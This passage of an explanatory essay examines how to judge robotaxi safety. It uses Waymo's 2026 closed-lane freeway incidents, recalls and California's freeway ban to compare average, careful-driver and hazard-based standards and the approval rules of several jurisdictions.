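Shared software can also link failures in different cars. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state acted after robotaxis drove through construction zones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the US. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

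### Measuring shared failures

Waymo can reply that its crash rate doesn't depend on assuming that safeguards fail independently, because the rate already includes crashes that every safeguard failed to prevent. But developers also cite multiple layers of safeguards when arguing that their systems are safe against failures too rare to have affected that rate.

To test such an argument, a developer needs to know what share of the driving model's dangerous errors the next check also misses. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 such errors, all caught by the check. If the model made one every 10,000 hours, a fleet driving Waymo's weekly mileage at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 19 weeks to collect them. The same fleet would need about 36 years to show that the share is below one in 10,000. Road data alone could therefore support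 a claim that a check makes failures 100 times rarer, but could hardly support a claim that it makes them 10,000 times rarer.

Researchers would have to find the errors without relying on either safeguard, or they would overlook the ones that both missed. People could label a random sample of recordings, or software could trace each object backward in time from the moment it was close and easy to identify. Researchers should report results separately for fog, darkness, wheelchair users and other difficult cases, since an average could hide a complete overlap in one of them. They could also add a monitor to the experiment suggested earlier, in which they leave one kind of event out of the training data, and test whether the monitor catches the model's errors on those events.

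To prepare for failures across a fleet, SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to practise emergency response with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. During an exercise, Waymo could send its remote assistants simulated requests from several hundred cars at once and measure how long each car waits for an answer.

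## Is a lower crash rate than human drivers' enough?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways over incidents that injured nobody. The ban can be justified despite the good crash record, because people use "safe" for at least three different standards.

### Three standards of safety

Under the average standard, a fleet is safe enough if it has fewer crashes per mile than human drivers would have on the same roads. Good performance in one situation can therefore make up for bad performance in another.

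The careful-driver standard compares the car with a careful and competent human in each situation. UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021, turns this comparison into a formula for one common situation. When a slower vehicle cuts in, and the car has had long enough to see it coming, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

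t = v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to lose that speed, and dividing by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take hold. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. At that speed difference, a car fails if it hits a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead, however well it drives the rest of the time.

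The hazard standard requires that no known hazard pose an unreasonable risk. As *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains, the developer's acceptance criteria define how much risk is unreasonable.

A hypothetical fleet shows how a car can meet the average standard but fail the hazard standard. The figures are serious injuries per billion miles.

| People injured | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
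| People in vehicles | 160 | 32 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 38 | 8 |
| Road workers | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 50 |

The fleet causes 75% fewer serious injuries than human drivers, but its developer knows that the cars sometimes drive into closed lanes. The developer's criterion is that the fleet should put no group in more danger than human drivers do, yet it puts road workers in five times as much. Reducing their risk to the level for human drivers would raise the overall reduction only from 75% to 79%, so the average gives the developer little reason to hurry. The problem would also be slow to appear in the driving record. In the first 100 million miles the fleet would injure one worker on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would injure none.

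The hazard standard also has a weakness, because software and people make different mistakes. Anyone who divides hazards finely enough will find one where an automated car does worse than people. For every billion miles driven, replacing the whole fleet with human drivers would spare eight workers but injure 158 other people. A sensible criterion must therefore consider how severe the harm is and how easily the developer can remove it. In this case, the developer could keep the cars off roads with closed lanes until engineers had fixed the fault. This would protect the workers and preserve most of the benefit elsewhere.

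### The argument for early deployment

Supporters of the average standard point to the deaths that occur while regulators wait for a better car. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Kalra and Groves, modelled US road deaths under policies that allowed automated cars onto the roads once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They varied their assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. In the model, the 10% policy saved more lives over the long term than the stricter policies, in some cases more than half a million.

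About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save about 400 lives a year. If a car that is 75% safer would arrive five years later whichever policy the regulator chose, deploying the first cars now would save about 2,000 lives in the meantime. Early deployment may also bring the better car sooner, because developers learn from the miles driven.

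Waiting can still save more lives if early deployment delays the better car. That car would save 3,000 lives a year at the same share of miles, so a public backlash that kept it off the roads for one extra year would cancel the gain from starting early. Such a backlash is possible, since Cruise lost its driverless service in San Francisco after a single crash.

The argument also assumes that somebody knows the car is 10% safer. A fleet would have to drive about 22 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating a 10% lower death rate, calculated with the method from Kalra and Paddock's earlier RAND report. If the car were in fact 10% more dangerous, early deployment would cause 400 additional deaths a year. The argument is therefore much stronger for Waymo's cars on city streets, where the reduction in injuries is large and well measured, than for cars from a company with no record.

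### Negligence, shifted risk and broken laws

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a better average than human drivers' is not enough to define safety. One of their concerns is negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and injures someone cannot escape liability by pointing to 20 years of clean driving, because a court considers what the driver did on that occasion. Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same duty of care.

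They also object to moving risk onto vulnerable people. In the invented fleet, passengers get most of the benefit, while road workers, who never chose to ride in the cars, face most of the new danger. This is a good exchange if judged only by the average, but the workers might reasonably disagree, particularly if the developer knows about the fault and could remove it.

A car can also break the law many times without hitting anyone, as Waymo's cars did when they passed stopped school buses. In April 2026, California approved rules that let police cite a company for its driverless cars' moving violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). European law is less clear on such behaviour. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation use human driving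 as a baseline but leave unclear how developers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

Human drivers break the same laws, and most are never caught. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin along with the Waymo car. If a regulator withdrew a fleet over behaviour that people get away with every day, more people could be injured. But a software fault that has already appeared several times warrants stricter treatment than a driver's bad habit, because it affects thousands of cars rather than one until the company fixes it, and the company usually finds out about it well before anyone is hurt.

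### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo had known since the spring that its cars could enter closed freeway lanes. According to its July recall filing with NHTSA, which covers 3,871 vehicles, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes with active construction.

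According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better detection alone would not have fixed the priority problem. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and its internal Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June.

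The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the November recall documents cited in Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

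On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The restriction covers both of the company's permits, for public service and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. A spokesperson told KQED that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in other states.

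Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. According to Rivers' account of the documents, the one for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. It had no final fix at the end of the month, and Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Waymo took a similar interim step in the flood recall, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the permanent remedy. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished installing the fix for this recall on 6 November.

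Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. This is weak evidence of safety, because 11 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it excludes these incidents, and the reported reduction in serious crashes would have been the same even if a car had hit a worker.

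A car that drives between cones into a work zone fails the careful-driver standard. People do this too, but nobody has published how often per closure, so Waymo's cars may be better or worse than the average driver here. The DMV didn't need that comparison because it relied on a known hazard recurring after a fix, which is close to the hazard standard. The ban could still lead to more injuries if Waymo's cars were safer overall on these freeways, since some passengers will now travel them in cars with human drivers. Waymo has not published enough freeway data to show whether its cars were safer.

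### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo doesn't rely on crash rates alone when it decides whether to release software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company uses, and calls the choice between average outcomes and behaviour in single events a "false choice". The criteria build on the safety case approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them to new areas, new vehicles and software updates that affect safety.

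The criteria include versions of all three standards:

- **Average:** Waymo predicts the new release's collisions per million miles at each level of severity, using real and simulated collisions and near misses. It compares the prediction with a human benchmark and with earlier releases.
- **Careful driver:** Waymo tests the software in conflicts that other road users start. It compares the results with a reference, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict.
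- **Hazards:** Engineers list possible causes of harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and reduce those that exceed a risk target. A separate review covers scenarios that could cause severe injuries, and considers how quickly new ones are still turning up.

Other criteria cover traffic law, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop or slow down where they shouldn't. For important traffic rules, Waymo compares the predicted rate of violations per mile, or the rate of success per encounter, with a target. A car could therefore miss a target for obeying school bus rules without hitting anyone.

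The criteria also involve some averaging. Waymo grades the collision tests by groups of scenarios, and results better than the reference can offset worse ones in the same group. Suppose a release does better in 30 of 100 scenarios and worse in 10. The group shows a clear gain, but all 10 losses might involve people on mobility scooters. The separate review of pedestrians and cyclists could catch this pattern if reviewers look closely enough at those cases.

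Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results because, as Favarò and colleagues explain, nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into one number. Instead, people treat each result as a signal and weigh them together, and a steering committee and the Safety Board oversee the decision. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a stricter process, in which a system that fails any prescriptive test is rejected before anyone weighs its risks. If one of those tests were "do not enter a coned-off lane", a system that failed it would be rejected even if its predicted crash rate were low. At Waymo, engineers assess the risk of any requirement that has not passed verification, and track it if they rate it above "Very Low".

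Judgement of this kind can include evidence that a formula would leave out, but outsiders cannot check it without the thresholds. Favarò and colleagues leave out all targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The June freeway update presumably went through this process. Either the tests missed the kinds of closure that caused problems in October, or Waymo saw the remaining risk and accepted it. The public documents don't show which.

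### What approval rules require of learned components

**United Nations.** The global rules of June 2026, which include the safety case and competent-driver standard, take two legal forms. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is for countries, such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own. The first form should take effect in early 2027, while each country using the second has to write it into national law. The rules set no detection rate for a learned component, so the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it in the safety case. UN Regulation 156, already in force, covers retraining indirectly by requiring the manufacturer to get a new or extended approval if a software update affects something the authority approved.

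The EU's 2022 regulation, now in force, gives one death per ten million hours of operation, for the whole vehicle, as an indicative criterion for entering the market. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, about 2.7 times stricter than the US human rate in 2013. As adopted, the regulation allowed approval only in small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 of one type a year. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to this kind of law, but when the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including data quality and human oversight.

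Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. A car must separately have an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences, so a clean crash record would not excuse repeated offences. The Act has no special test for learned components. In 2025 the government set a target of fully implementing the Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

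In the United States, no federal agency approves driving software before a company uses it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, but none of these standards tests how a learned component drives. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once the software is in use. States decide who may operate self-driving vehicles. California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, giving its DMV more data and new enforcement tools. According to a California State Assembly briefing (2026), these changes are the most significant since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

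In China, companies need government approval before they add or change automated driving functions through an online update. This gives the Chinese government a say over retrained software, which US regulators don't have. In December 2025, the industry ministry conditionally approved the first two car models that can drive themselves in limited conditions with a driver ready to take over. Robotaxis operate under local permits. In early 2026, the ministry was still drafting a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving.

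### Who checks the evidence

Under the UN and EU systems, a national authority approves the vehicle, usually with help from a technical service that audits the manufacturer and runs tests. These bodies can demand documents that the public never sees, but they know far less about the manufacturer's neural networks than the manufacturer does. In California, the DMV decides where a company may drive, and the utilities regulator, CPUC (2026), separately reviews the passenger safety plan. Waymo's own employees weigh the twelve results for its releases.

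Outsiders could judge much more if companies published a few things they already have. The most useful would be the threshold for each release criterion, set before testing, and the result. Readers could then see whether a release passed easily, passed narrowly or went ahead despite a failure, and the company could explain any exception.

As with school buses, Waymo could publish how many freeway closures its cars encountered. The 11 incidents would mean a failure rate of about 1% if the cars encountered 1,000 closures, which would be alarming on a road with workers present, but only about one in 9,000 if they encountered 100,000.

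One year of crash statistics for freeways, or for smaller groups such as road workers and wheelchair users, would be too sparse to prove much, but regulators could collect the data from every company in a common format and combine several years. Some of the details are commercially sensitive, and a company may fear that rivals or lawyers will misuse them. An independent body with full access could examine the sensitive parts and publish only its findings, as long as the company could not choose which findings to release.
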